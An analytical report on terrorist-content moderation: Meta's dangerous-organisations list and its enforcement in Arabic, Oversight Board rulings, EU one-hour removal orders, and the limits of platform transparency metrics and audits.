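A single viewer's recording was enough for the video to spread despite the quick cut-off, according to Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022). People watched one copy on Streamable, a small video site, more than 3 million times before the site removed it. Many came through links on larger platforms. *How Twitch took down Buffalo shooter's stream in under 2 minutes* (Grayson, 2022) reports that Facebook users shared one such link 46,000 times and that it stayed up for more than 10 hours.

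Facebook told Ofcom, the British regulator, that most of what spread on its services was links to other sites, not the footage itself (*The Buffalo Attack*, 2022). If that is right, the shared hashes may have worked well on Facebook while people watched the video on other sites. Many of the smaller sites did not belong to GIFCT and could not use its hash database, and GIFCT had not yet carried out its 2021 plan to add links to the database. Five days after the attack, Tech Against Terrorism had identified 105 distinct copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms.

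The published view counts do not show whether more people saw the Buffalo video than the Christchurch one. The 4,000 views are for an original that Facebook removed, and the 3 million are for a copy on another site. Nobody has published a total for either attack. GIFCT points out that the number of versions also does not show how many people saw or shared them.

Some experts told Ofcom that GIFCT's database and protocol had significantly reduced the spread of terrorist images on members' platforms since Christchurch. But Ofcom compared Buffalo with a shooting spree in Memphis four months later, part of which the gunman broadcast on Facebook. GIFCT activated the same protocol both times, yet the Memphis footage spread much less. By the end of 2025, GIFCT's database contained 3,703 hashes from Memphis and 46,280 from Buffalo. Ofcom concluded that the industry's response had very little effect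 on how far the footage spread, and that promotion by a small group of committed followers could matter more.

Two cases are too few to support that conclusion. The Memphis attack apparently had no ideological motive, so fewer people wanted to promote the footage, and without the protocol both videos might have spread further. The comparison does show that a video's limited spread is weak evidence of good moderation. Platforms had become much faster at ending a live broadcast and sharing what they knew, but they had not shown that they could keep an attack video from a mass audience.

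Surviving copies can do harm long after the first day. The Buffalo gunman wrote in his diary that he first saw the Christchurch footage on the message board 4chan, where he began spending time in 2020. New Zealand officials told Ofcom that people had sent Christchurch victims videos of both attacks, along with hateful messages. BuzzFeed News reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, called for a law against graphic images and videos made by perpetrators. Such a law would again raise the question of how to treat news excerpts, this time with criminal penalties involved.

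## Meta's list of dangerous organisations and its enforcement in Arabic

Facebook's Christchurch ban covered a single video, while Meta's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy limits what users may say about thousands of people and groups, some of which govern the places where those users live. Meta publishes the policy, but which posts come down also depends on who is on the company's list, what instructions its moderators have and the confidence threshold at which its software acts. All three can differ between languages.

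### How the policy works

Nobody on the list may have a presence on Facebook or Instagram, and nobody else may run an account for them. Meta divides the list into two tiers, which determine what other users may say about those listed.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | Terrorist, hate and large criminal organisations | Armed groups that fight states or armies without deliberately targeting civilians, and groups that prepare or advocate future violence |
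| Glorifying their violence | Banned | Banned |
| Supporting them | All support banned, including passing on official statements | Only material support banned, such as money or recruitment |
| Mentioning them without a clear purpose | Meta may remove the post | No general ban |

The exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation apply in both tiers. Neutral discussion must not express a positive judgement, a difficult condition when the listed group runs schools and courts. Facebook once removed an Urdu-language newspaper's post about a Taliban announcement on reopening education to women and girls because it treated the post as praise.

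Until December 2023, Meta banned "praise" of Tier 1 groups, which included speaking positively about them. The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta had admitted internally that the policy censored more speech than the company intended. In August 2023, Meta allowed more discussion of subjects such as elections and peace agreements, and in December it replaced "praise" with "glorification", which concerns violence or hatred. However, Meta can still remove a positive remark about a Tier 1 group as an "unclear reference", even if the remark does not glorify violence.

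### What the leaked list contained

In 2021 The Intercept's *Revealed* published a copy of the list, which then had more than 4,000 entries in three tiers. Terrorism accounted for 70 percent of Tier 1, and most of those entries were Middle Eastern and South Asian organisations and people. Nearly 1,000 entries had an American sanctions list as their stated source, and some included passport and phone numbers from it.

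Governments impose sanctions for reasons of foreign policy as well as safety, so copying their lists had odd results. Facebook put the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company and a British-based Palestinian aid organisation in the same tier as al-Shabaab. The full list also included more than 200 musical acts and a 14-year-old Kashmiri child soldier who had died.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, said the heaviest penalties fell on Muslim regions and communities. She contrasted this with Tier 3, where Facebook had placed hundreds of mostly white American militias that users could discuss freely. Facebook replied that it sorted groups by behaviour. It had more than 250 white supremacist groups in its highest tiers, while the United Nations, the European Union and five Western governments together had designated 13.

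Facebook went far beyond governments in listing white supremacists, but it also inherited a very long American list of mostly Muslim people and groups. Only a few dozen of its more than 1,000 terrorist groups were based in North America or western Europe. The strictest rules therefore affected political discussions most outside those regions. This does not prove bias, because violent groups are not spread evenly around the world.

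Meta refuses to publish the list, so users have to avoid praising the people on it without knowing who they are. The company says publication would help banned groups evade the rules, put employees at risk and expose it to lawsuits. The legal risk is real, since the Italian far-right group CasaPound took Facebook to court. But Facebook gave The Intercept no information about specific threats to staff, and many of the names already appear on public American lists.

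Meta also rarely removes names from the list. In 2022 it used its delisting process fewer than ten times. It has since introduced new criteria and regular audits, but it will not remove anyone who is still on the relevant American lists, however much their behaviour has changed. Just Security argues that Facebook must acknowledge that it makes its own decisions about whom to ban.

### The exception for Abdullah Öcalan

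Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been in a Turkish island prison since 1999. Both he and the PKK are on Meta's list. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted his picture and invited people to discuss his solitary confinement. The user's suggestions included protests, legal action, reading groups and memes. Facebook's software flagged the post. A moderator removed it as support for Öcalan and the PKK, and a second moderator agreed with that decision.

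The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body funded by Meta. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations. According to the Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, Facebook discovered while preparing its reply that it had failed to transfer some guidance to its new review system in 2018. The guidance, written in 2017 partly because of international concern about Öcalan's treatment, let users discuss the prison conditions of people on the list. A copy remained in a training annex, where moderators were unlikely to find it.

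The second review could not correct the mistake because it relied on the same incomplete instructions. An audit based on those instructions would also have marked the removal as correct. Moderators also had little reason to question the instructions. One told The Intercept that the company compares moderators' decisions with one another, so they try to predict what most of their colleagues would decide. Comparing decisions this way rewards agreement even when everyone is missing the same rule.

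Facebook restored the post in April 2021 but told the Board that it was not technically feasible to count how many other posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. It did not collect error rates for individual rules within the policy, so the number of wrongful removals remains unknown.

The Board found that the post should have stayed up even without the lost guidance, because the user had endorsed neither violence nor the PKK. It also objected to keeping the exception secret. If the public rules had included it, users could have pointed out the error years earlier. The current public policy includes the exception and explicitly allows users to discuss the human rights of people on the list.

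Correcting the text may not fix Meta's classifiers, because Meta trains them on moderators' decisions. Three years of mistaken removals could have trained them to flag similar posts. The Board asked Facebook to examine its automated systems and exclude such errors from the training data where necessary. Meta declined to do the evaluation, according to a later Board decision summarised by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. An AI company could face the same problem when it replaces a model, because the new model might not have learned an exception that the old one had.

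### The ban on calling a listed person "shaheed"

Meta lost the Öcalan exception by accident, but it deliberately allowed no exceptions for the Arabic word "shaheed". The usual English translation is "martyr", although people also use the word for victims of accidents, wars and natural disasters, and as a first name. When it referred to a person on the list, Meta treated it as praise and removed the post, even if the post was a news report.

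Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The company began reconsidering its rule on the word in 2020 but could not agree on a new one, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice.

The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* gives examples of posts that the rule would remove. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road that is named after a listed person and has “shaheed” in its name. In another, a human rights defender condemns a government for executing a listed person without trial. A third is a government press release that confirms a listed person's death and uses the honorific.

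All of these posts broke the rule as Meta had written it, so even a moderator who made no mistakes would have to remove them. The rule also made mistakes more likely. Someone might call a relative killed in an attack "shaheed" and condemn the attackers by name, and a moderator or classifier might wrongly take the word to refer to the attackers. Better enforcement could prevent that error, but Meta would have to change the rule to allow the complaint about the road.

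Each violation also brought a "severe strike", which could lead to an account's suspension sooner than an ordinary strike would. The Board feared that journalists would avoid reporting on listed groups in the places where those groups mattered most.

#### The alternatives

Meta suggested two alternatives to the ban. It could allow the word only in posts that qualified for an exception, such as news reporting, and showed no sign of violence. Or it could generally allow the word unless the post broke another rule or showed a sign of violence. Meta told the Board that the first alternative would be significantly harder to build, because moderators would have to establish the context of every post. That would require much more human review and probably cause more errors.

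The Board chose a version of the second option. It reduced Meta's six signs of violence to three: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. It rejected "military language" and references to property damage as too broad. The Board also wanted the exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation to apply even when one of the three signs was present, because a news report about a militant's death will often show him armed.

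#### The evidence about harm

Nobody had shown that calling listed people "shaheed" caused violence, although the Board acknowledged individual cases in which a desire for martyrdom had been linked to violent acts. The Board was about to finish its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It delayed publication and commissioned a study of how people used the word during the war that followed. Of the more than 12,000 public posts studied, only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the posts described Palestinian casualties without mentioning anybody on the list.

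The study is good evidence of what the word ordinarily means, but weaker evidence of what would happen if Meta lifted the ban. The sample included only posts that Meta had left up, so it may have missed posts by Hamas supporters that had already been removed. Most of the sampled posts were also outside the ban because they did not refer to a listed person.

A minority of the Board disagreed with the recommendation. Some would have kept the ban because terrorist groups use the word to honour attackers, which can help them recruit. Others thought that without good data on either the harm or the number of wrongful removals, Meta should err on the side of safety. The majority gave more weight to the restriction on speech, which Meta had acknowledged, and noted that the bans on glorification, support and incitement would remain.

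#### What changed afterwards

Meta tested the proposed rule on real posts from countries where people often used the word. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) says initial results showed that the three signs, together with Meta's other rules, caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately. In July 2024 Meta agreed to adopt the Board's approach in full.

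Meta was less forthcoming about the list and the accuracy of its enforcement. When the Board asked for the number of entries in each tier, Meta refused, arguing that totals without the full list would be "data without meaning". Such totals would be unlikely to help a terrorist group evade the rules, and they would at least show whether the list was growing. Meta also said it did not expect to publish accuracy figures by language or region, which were the most relevant to the dispute over "shaheed".

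The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives one measurement of the change. The Board's data team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts. The daily number of posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent.

Meta removing fewer posts could explain this, but the news had also changed. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, a few days before the second period began, and people would have written more about death and martyrdom whatever Meta's rules were. The count also includes every meaning of the word, and does not show how many of the extra posts the old rule would have removed or whether any of them glorified violence.

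### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The "shaheed" rule was only one reason Meta removed posts by Arabic speakers. In May 2021 Israeli police clashed with Palestinians at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, and Israel and Hamas then fought for 11 days. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts about these events. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), the consultancy that had assessed GIFCT.

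BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. The review, quoted in Madhyamam's *Meta reverses blanket ban on the word ‘Shaheed’*, found an "adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them.

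Enforcement was uneven partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts much more thoroughly. Some Arabic posts also went to moderators who did not know the dialect. Because Hamas was on the list and governed Gaza, a Palestinian who discussed local politics was also more likely to break the policy than an Israeli who did the same.

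A contractor's employee took terms from a US Treasury sanctions list that included the al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group, and mistakenly blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results, although al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest sites.

BSR found several kinds of unintentional bias but no intention to discriminate. Although the public rules were the same in both languages, enforcement differed because of the systems Meta had built and the people it had hired.

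### The lower thresholds of October 2023

Meta later built a Hebrew classifier, but during the next war its enforcement also differed by region. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid a comment automatically if its software was at least 80 percent certain that the comment was hostile speech. After the Hamas attack and a surge in hostile comments, the company lowered the threshold to 40 percent for much of the Middle East, and then to 25 percent for the Palestinian territories.

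A comment that the software scored at 30 percent would have been hidden if it came from the Palestinian territories, but would have stayed visible elsewhere in the region and in most of the world. If the scores were accurate, between 60 and 75 percent of comments scoring from 25 to 40 percent broke no rule, so most of the additional comments that Meta hid at the lowest threshold would have been permissible.

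Such a measure is defensible in an emergency, when hostile comments arrive faster than moderators can read them. Hiding a comment is also easier to reverse than deleting it. But the people it harmed were mainly those living through the war and trying to describe it, and they could not have learned from the public rules that the standard had changed.

In December 2023 Human Rights Watch published *Meta's Broken Promises*, a collection of 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries in which Facebook or Instagram had removed or suppressed content about Israel and Palestine. Human Rights Watch judged that 1,049 of the cases involved peaceful content supporting Palestinians. The other case involved content supporting Israel.

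Human Rights Watch found the cases by asking users to send them in. People who felt wronged and had seen the request were much more likely to be included, so the figures cannot show what share of Palestinian posts Meta removed, or that it treated pro-Palestinian content a thousand times worse. Human Rights Watch itself warned that the sample might not reflect the overall pattern. The cases are more useful as evidence of particular failures. In more than 300 of them, for example, users could not appeal because the appeal function did not work properly.

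### Meta's changes since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta reversed direction and raised the level of confidence its software needed before removing a post. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals might have been mistakes. It also switched off automated systems that made too many errors, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It would rely more on user reports for less serious violations.

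According to PPC Land, the software would still look for terrorism and other serious violations, so the new approach should have affected terrorist content less than, say, insults. But Social Media Today noted that Meta was taking less action on content from dangerous organisations in the second quarter of 2025. Removals could have fallen because there was less such content, or because Meta was removing less by mistake or missing more.

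Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, had objected to a similar earlier figure, arguing that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. The objection is sound, because a company that removed nothing would make no wrongful removals.

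If people saw more violations, that would suggest Meta had gone too far. The company's estimates for violent and graphic content on Facebook did rise, but it also changed how it measured this content.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Starting point |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
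| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the largest jump came when reviewers began labelling the samples differently. The later figures therefore do not isolate the effect of the higher thresholds either. The category also covers much more than terrorism, including footage of accidents and wars.

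Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a fairer measure than a count of mistakes. Meta estimates it from samples of the content it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025). The estimate has stayed around 90 percent, although Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

A worldwide average can hide a serious problem in one language. Suppose 5 percent of Meta's removals are in Arabic and only 60 percent of those are correct, while 92 percent of the rest are correct. Just over 90 percent of all removals would still be correct, even though four in ten Arabic removals were wrong.

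Precision also depends on the rules the company chooses. Under the old ban on "shaheed", Meta could have removed every post complaining about a road named after a listed person and counted each removal as correct.

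## The European Union's one-hour removal orders

Meta wrote the rules it enforces and can change them, but in the European Union a national authority can also order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour. *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* has given authorities this power since June 2022. An order must give reasons, and the user who posted the material can challenge it in court.

### What the Regulation covers

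The Regulation's definition of terrorist content covers incitement to terrorist offences, soliciting people to commit them or to join a terrorist group, instructions for committing them, and threats. The definition is narrower than Meta's policy. A group's presence on the EU's sanctions list is an "important factor" in the assessment, but not a decisive one. A post that calls a dead militant a martyr would count as incitement only if it advocated terrorist offences and created a danger that someone might commit one.

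The exemption for education, journalism, art, research and countering terrorism also protects polemical and controversial views in public debate. Whoever assesses the material must determine the "true purpose" of publishing it.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose the Dutch authority, ATKM, finds a recruitment video on a file-sharing service whose European base is in Ireland. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, WODC, reports that ATKM's staff search by hand because they have no automated detection tools. Normally more than one reviewer checks the video against the definition of terrorist content and considers freedom of expression. ATKM then asks the police whether removing the video would disrupt an investigation.

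ATKM must explain the procedure to the company at least 12 hours before sending it a first order, except in an emergency. The order gives the video's exact web address, the type of terrorist content and the reasons. ATKM sends the order to the company's contact point, with a copy to the Irish authority.

The company then has one hour to remove the video or block it throughout the EU. The hour starts later if the order contains obvious errors or if a technical fault makes compliance impossible. The company must keep a copy of the video for six months.

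The company must also make information about the removal available to the uploader, who can ask for the reasons or a copy of the order. ATKM can forbid this disclosure on public security grounds for up to six weeks, and then for up to six more. After receiving the reasons, the uploader has 48 hours to ask the Irish authority to review the order. That authority has 72 hours to decide whether the order seriously or manifestly breaches the Regulation or fundamental rights. It can also start a review itself within 72 hours of receiving its copy of the order.

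If the Irish authority finds such a breach, the order lapses and the company must restore the video, but the company can still remove it under its own rules. The uploader can also sue, but in a Dutch court, even if they live in Spain.

Repeated orders can lead to wider duties. A company's home authority can declare it "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after two final orders in 12 months. The company must then take "specific measures" to protect its service. It chooses the measures, and the authority cannot require it to use automated tools or to monitor everything users post. If it uses automated tools, people must oversee them. X's *TERREG Report 2025* gives the company's terms of use and its reporting tools for users as examples of its measures, though large platforms had both long before the Regulation.

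Users can complain to the company about removals that result from specific measures, and the company must tell them the outcome within two weeks. Each country sets its own penalties, but a company that systematically or persistently misses the one-hour deadline must face fines of up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The French decision against a one-hour rule

Critics feared the Regulation would lead companies to remove lawful posts. *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, Albus's chapter on the academic debate, attributes this concern to the short deadline, the high fines and authorities' power to issue orders without a judge. Companies risk a fine if they miss the deadline but usually lose very little by deleting a lawful post.

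An order requires a company to remove only the material the authority specifies. The greater risk is probably that companies will remove borderline material before any authority asks, to avoid receiving orders.

France's parliament had already adopted a similar rule in May 2020. The Avia law gave companies one hour to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material after an official notified them. They had 24 hours to remove obviously illegal hate speech. More than 60 senators referred the law to the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French legislation, according to the Library of Congress' *France* (2020). The law professor Nadine Strossen (2020) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, filed a submission against the law.

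On 18 June the Council struck down the main provisions. It objected to the one-hour rule because officials alone decided what was illegal, and a company could not get a judge's ruling before it had to comply. A single failure could bring a criminal penalty. Digital Watch's *French Constitutional Council strikes down Avia Law* (2020) quotes the Council's conclusion that the restriction on expression was "not necessary, adapted nor proportionate".

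The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warned in 2019 that the draft Regulation endangered rights and proposed more safeguards, according to its *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026). Lawmakers replied in the final text that terrorist content spreads too quickly for a longer deadline, and that written reasons, review by a second country, access to the courts and the duty to restore material would protect users. They also told governments to ensure that penalties do not encourage companies to remove lawful material. A European Commission official was still defending the safeguards to sceptical members of the European Parliament in April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Commission gives MEPs a positive initial assessment of the regulation*.

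The reply answers only part of the French objection. The police may still issue the order, and the company must still comply before a judge can consider the case. All the new protections take effect after the removal, which may be too late for a post about that day's news. However, in August 2022 the Constitutional Council upheld a French law implementing the Regulation, so the Avia decision did not rule out every one-hour deadline.

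### How many orders authorities have issued

Member states were slow to start using the new power. In January 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against 22 of the 27, chiefly because they had not designated the required authorities (European Commission, 2024). Member states had issued 349 orders by the end of that year. The number rose after the Hamas attack of 7 October, particularly in Germany, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders*.

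The Commission's full evaluation was due in June 2024 but appeared in late November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) gives its main figures, and national reports add some detail.

| Issued by | Period | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All member states | June 2022 to December 2023 | 349 | |
| All member states | July 2023 to October 2026 | More than 3,400 | Content removed in 92% of cases, as of April 2025 |
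| Germany | 2024 | 482 | |
| Germany | 2025 | 245 | 0.8% not carried out |
| Netherlands | 2024 and 2025 | About 330 | Almost all carried out on time |
| Ireland | 2025 | 1 | Content removed |

The Dutch orders made up around 20 percent of the EU total for 2024 and 2025, which implies a total of about 1,650. Germany issued 727 in those two years, so the two countries account for roughly two-thirds of all orders. Each order applies across the EU, so German and Dutch officials have a large influence on what people in the other 25 countries can see.

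If these counts are comparable, member states issued about 1,400 orders in the first ten months of 2026, twice the monthly rate of the previous two years. The available figures do not show which countries were responsible.

Most orders cross borders. Germany sent 203 of its 245 orders in 2025 to companies based elsewhere, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Ireland, where several of the largest American platforms have their European headquarters, did not issue its first order until 2025 (Irish Examiner, *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*). Irish authorities play a larger role in reviewing other countries' orders and supervising the platforms.

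Compliance is high, but the 92 percent figure does not show how many companies met the one-hour deadline or why the other 8 percent of cases failed. One possible reason, according to the Dutch evaluation, is that companies with no office or representative in the EU are hard to reach. The evaluation also found that the slowest part of the process comes before the hour begins, while officials assess the content, prepare the order and consult the police. The one-hour deadline is therefore a poor guide to how long a video stays online.

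### Referrals and platforms' own removals

Authorities use referrals far more often than removal orders. A referral points a company to material and leaves the company to decide whether the material breaks its own rules. Member states sent almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026 through PERCI, a system run by Europol, or more than 50 for every removal order. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), German orders fell by half in 2025 because companies were removing more content after referrals.

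A referral saves time and paperwork, and the company remains free to refuse. But it moves the legal decision from a public authority to a private company. The user gets no official statement of why the material is terrorist content and has no order to challenge in court. The Netherlands is one of the few member states that use only binding orders. WODC recommends that the government consider adding referrals, while acknowledging that opponents see a loss of legal protection.

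Even referrals are few compared with the removals platforms make on their own initiative. Facebook removed 56 million pieces of terrorist propaganda in 2022, nearly 300 times the number of referrals and orders combined in more than three years. The comparison is rough because Facebook's figure is global, but the Regulation's strongest safeguards still apply to a tiny share of removals.

### What the figures cannot show about mistakes

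A compliance rate measures only whether companies obeyed removal orders. If an authority wrongly ordered the removal of a journalist's film and the company deleted it within the hour, the case would count as a success.

The number of challenges is not a good substitute. Nobody has lodged an objection or appeal against a Dutch order. WODC found no sign that ATKM systematically orders the removal of lawful content, but the evaluators caution that no court has ever reviewed how ATKM applies the definition. Challenges are unlikely in any case, because a propagandist has little reason to identify himself to a court and a witness in a war zone may not know that a Dutch court is open to him.

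Better evidence that ATKM is careful comes from its estimate that about three-quarters of the content it flags never leads to an order, because the content falls in a grey area or is no longer online. However, the estimate is self-reported and does not separate the two reasons.

FRA is more critical of moderation by authorities and platforms generally. It interviewed practitioners and other experts between July 2024 and January 2025 and found that the rules were difficult to interpret and that there was a risk of over-removal. It also found that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. Because these findings come from interviews, they don't show how often the problems occur.

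Independent experts could measure the error rate by reviewing a random sample of the removed material. Companies must keep copies for six months, but the Regulation allows access to them only for complaints and legal challenges, or to prevent, investigate and prosecute terrorist offences. Outside researchers therefore have no right to see them, and neither do war-crimes investigators whose cases do not involve terrorism. Audits under the Digital Services Act, a broader EU law, are a separate check on the largest services.

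The figures also cannot show whether the Regulation has reduced terrorist content overall. The Commission concluded that the rules had been effective in curbing terrorism and extremism online, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026). The published numbers better support the Dutch evaluators' more cautious conclusion. The evaluators found that orders worked in individual cases, but nobody had measured how much terrorist content was online beforehand, and some of it has since moved to closed or encrypted services.

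### The duty to report threats to life

Article 14(5) of the Regulation requires a hosting company that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life to promptly tell criminal investigators in the countries concerned. If it cannot identify those countries, it must tell the authority in its home country and send the information to Europol. A company that fails to report can face a penalty.

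Companies must report only the imminent threats they know about. Under the Regulation's introductory text, they do not have to search for such threats, so a company that looks less will have less to report. The duty also covers only terrorist content. A threat to shoot classmates over a personal grudge would probably fall outside it, however imminent. The Regulation does not define "imminent", so moderators must judge whether a post is a plan or a boast.

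AI companies face the same problem of judgement when they decide what to refer to the police, but Article 14(5) applies to them only if they count as hosting companies under the Regulation.

### Whether the Regulation reaches a chatbot

If a chatbot gives a user instructions for making a bomb to use in a terrorist attack, the text could meet the Regulation's definition of terrorist content, because that definition does not depend on who or what wrote it. But the Regulation applies only to companies that store information provided by a user, at the user's request, and make it available to the public.

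An AI company may well store the conversation. Whether the user "provided" the answer is debatable, since the user wrote the request and the model generated the reply. The last condition, dissemination to the public, is much clearer. It means making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people, and only one person can see a private answer. The Regulation also excludes email and private messaging, which reach only the people a sender chooses. A private answer therefore almost certainly falls outside the Regulation, and the duty to report threats almost certainly doesn't cover a threat made in a private chat.

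There appears to be no official ruling on this point. A study for the Commission examined which companies count as hosting services. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes the study in *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784 addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online*, but does not mention chatbots in its summary.

The closest official decision came in August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). At the same time, it designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms, the category for services that store what users post and show it to the public. The Commission thus treated ChatGPT as a tool for finding information, which fits the reading above but does not settle how the Regulation on terrorist content applies.

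The Regulation can apply once a user publishes the conversation. If someone copies the instructions to a social network, an authority can order the network to remove them. If the AI company itself offers public links to conversations, it is probably acting as a hosting service for those pages, much like a file-sharing site, because the user has asked it to store the text and let anyone with the link read it. The Regulation would then cover the shared pages but not the company's private chats.

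A chatbot that replies publicly on a social network is a harder case. The reply is stored and public, but the network's own software may have written it, and the Regulation assumes that a user provided the material.

Extending removal orders to an AI's answers in private conversations would achieve little. An order has to give the exact web address of the material, and an authority would normally have no way to find a private conversation. Even if it found one, the user would already have read the answer.

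## Transparency reports and independent audits

Removal orders account for a tiny share of the terrorist content that platforms take down. For the rest, the public depends mainly on figures that the companies calculate and publish themselves.

### What the published figures measure

Meta reports up to five metrics for terrorist content. The values below are for Facebook in the last quarter of 2021 and come from Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022).

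| Figure | What it counts | Facebook, late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Items that Meta removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on | 7.7 million |
| Proactive rate | Share of those items that Meta found before a user reported them | 97.7% |
| Prevalence | Estimated share of all views that were views of violating content | At most 0.05% |
| Appealed content | Items for which users asked for a second review | 38,900 |
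| Restored content | Items that Meta put back or uncovered | 57,400 |

The number of items depends partly on how Meta counts them. Removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five items, while removing the same post on Instagram counts as one. As with Twitter's suspensions, a rise or fall in the total can have several causes.

Companies quote the proactive rate more readily than any other figure, and it is easy to misread. Suppose users upload 10,000 terrorist items to each of two platforms, and every removal is correct.

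| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Removed items found before any report | 990 | 7,200 |
| Items missed | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Proactive rate | 99% | 80% |
| Share of violations removed | 10% | 90% |

Platform A has the better proactive rate but leaves nine times as much terrorist content online. The rate is a share of what the company removed, so content it missed doesn't affect the rate. Meta's method also raises the rate slightly, because if a user reports a page and the reviewer finds a banned video on it, Meta counts the video as its own discovery unless somebody reported the video itself.

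Prevalence does account for missed items. Meta draws a sample of views, and at least two reviewers decide whether each one showed violating content, with a third to settle disagreements. The result reflects how often people saw the material. If Platform A's 9,000 missed items get 10 views each, out of a billion on the platform, prevalence is 0.009 percent. If one of those items is an attack video with 3 million views, it rises to about 0.31 percent.

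A bomb manual that 20 people read would barely change Meta's estimate of the share of views that contain terrorist content, even if one of those readers used it. Terrorist content is also so rare in Meta's samples that the company publishes only an upper limit. With simple random sampling, finding no violations in 6,000 views would show with 95 percent confidence that the true share is below about 0.05 percent. The amount of terrorist content could then double or halve without changing the published limit. Meta's sample also omits some languages and some parts of its services.

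YouTube publishes a similar estimate, the violative view rate, but it combines violations of all its rules except those on spam, so it doesn't measure terrorist content separately.

Appeals and restorations are the closest thing to a published count of mistakes. Meta warns against treating appeals as a measure of accuracy, because people appeal for many reasons. Restorations are better evidence, but they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. On Facebook, Meta restored about 7 items for every 1,000 it acted on as terrorist propaganda, and about 80 for every 1,000 it acted on as organised hate. Meta may have made far more mistakes about organised hate, or it may have found and corrected a larger share of them.

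### Checking the arithmetic

When Meta invited outside firms to check its figures, Sarang (2020) wrote in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* that "no company should grade its own homework." Meta chose the accounting firm EY, explained its systems to the auditors and gave them the data and evidence they requested. As the client, Meta presumably also paid EY, though it did not announce a fee. According to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), the official testing ran from October 2021 to March 2022.

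EY concluded in May 2022 that Meta had suitable controls and that its figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated in all material respects. According to Meta (2022), one of these controls is to calculate each figure at least twice, by separate methods, and investigate any difference above 0.1 percent.

EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on how the company identified, labelled and acted on violations. If a moderator mistook a witness's video for propaganda, EY could still confirm that Meta had counted the removal correctly. Prevalence also depends on reviewers' decisions about the sampled views, and EY did not assess those decisions.

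EY's work is therefore good evidence that Meta did not invent or badly miscount its figures, though it provides no evidence that the 7.7 million items were terrorist propaganda.

### Searching from outside

An outsider can also test a platform by looking for material that should not be there. The Counter Extremism Project (CEP), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter removal, ran such a test on YouTube from March to June 2018 and described it in *The eGLYPH Web Crawler*. CEP made hashes of 229 known Islamic State videos and clips and listed 183 words that the group's supporters often used. Every 20 minutes its software searched new uploads for items that matched both a hash and a word.

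CEP designed and ran the test itself, using the search interface that YouTube offers to outside programmers. It had no access to YouTube's internal records.

| | Online for under two hours | Online for two hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1,026 (76%) | 322 (24%) |
| Total views | 14,801 (9%) | 148,590 (91%) |
| Average views per upload | 14 | 461 |

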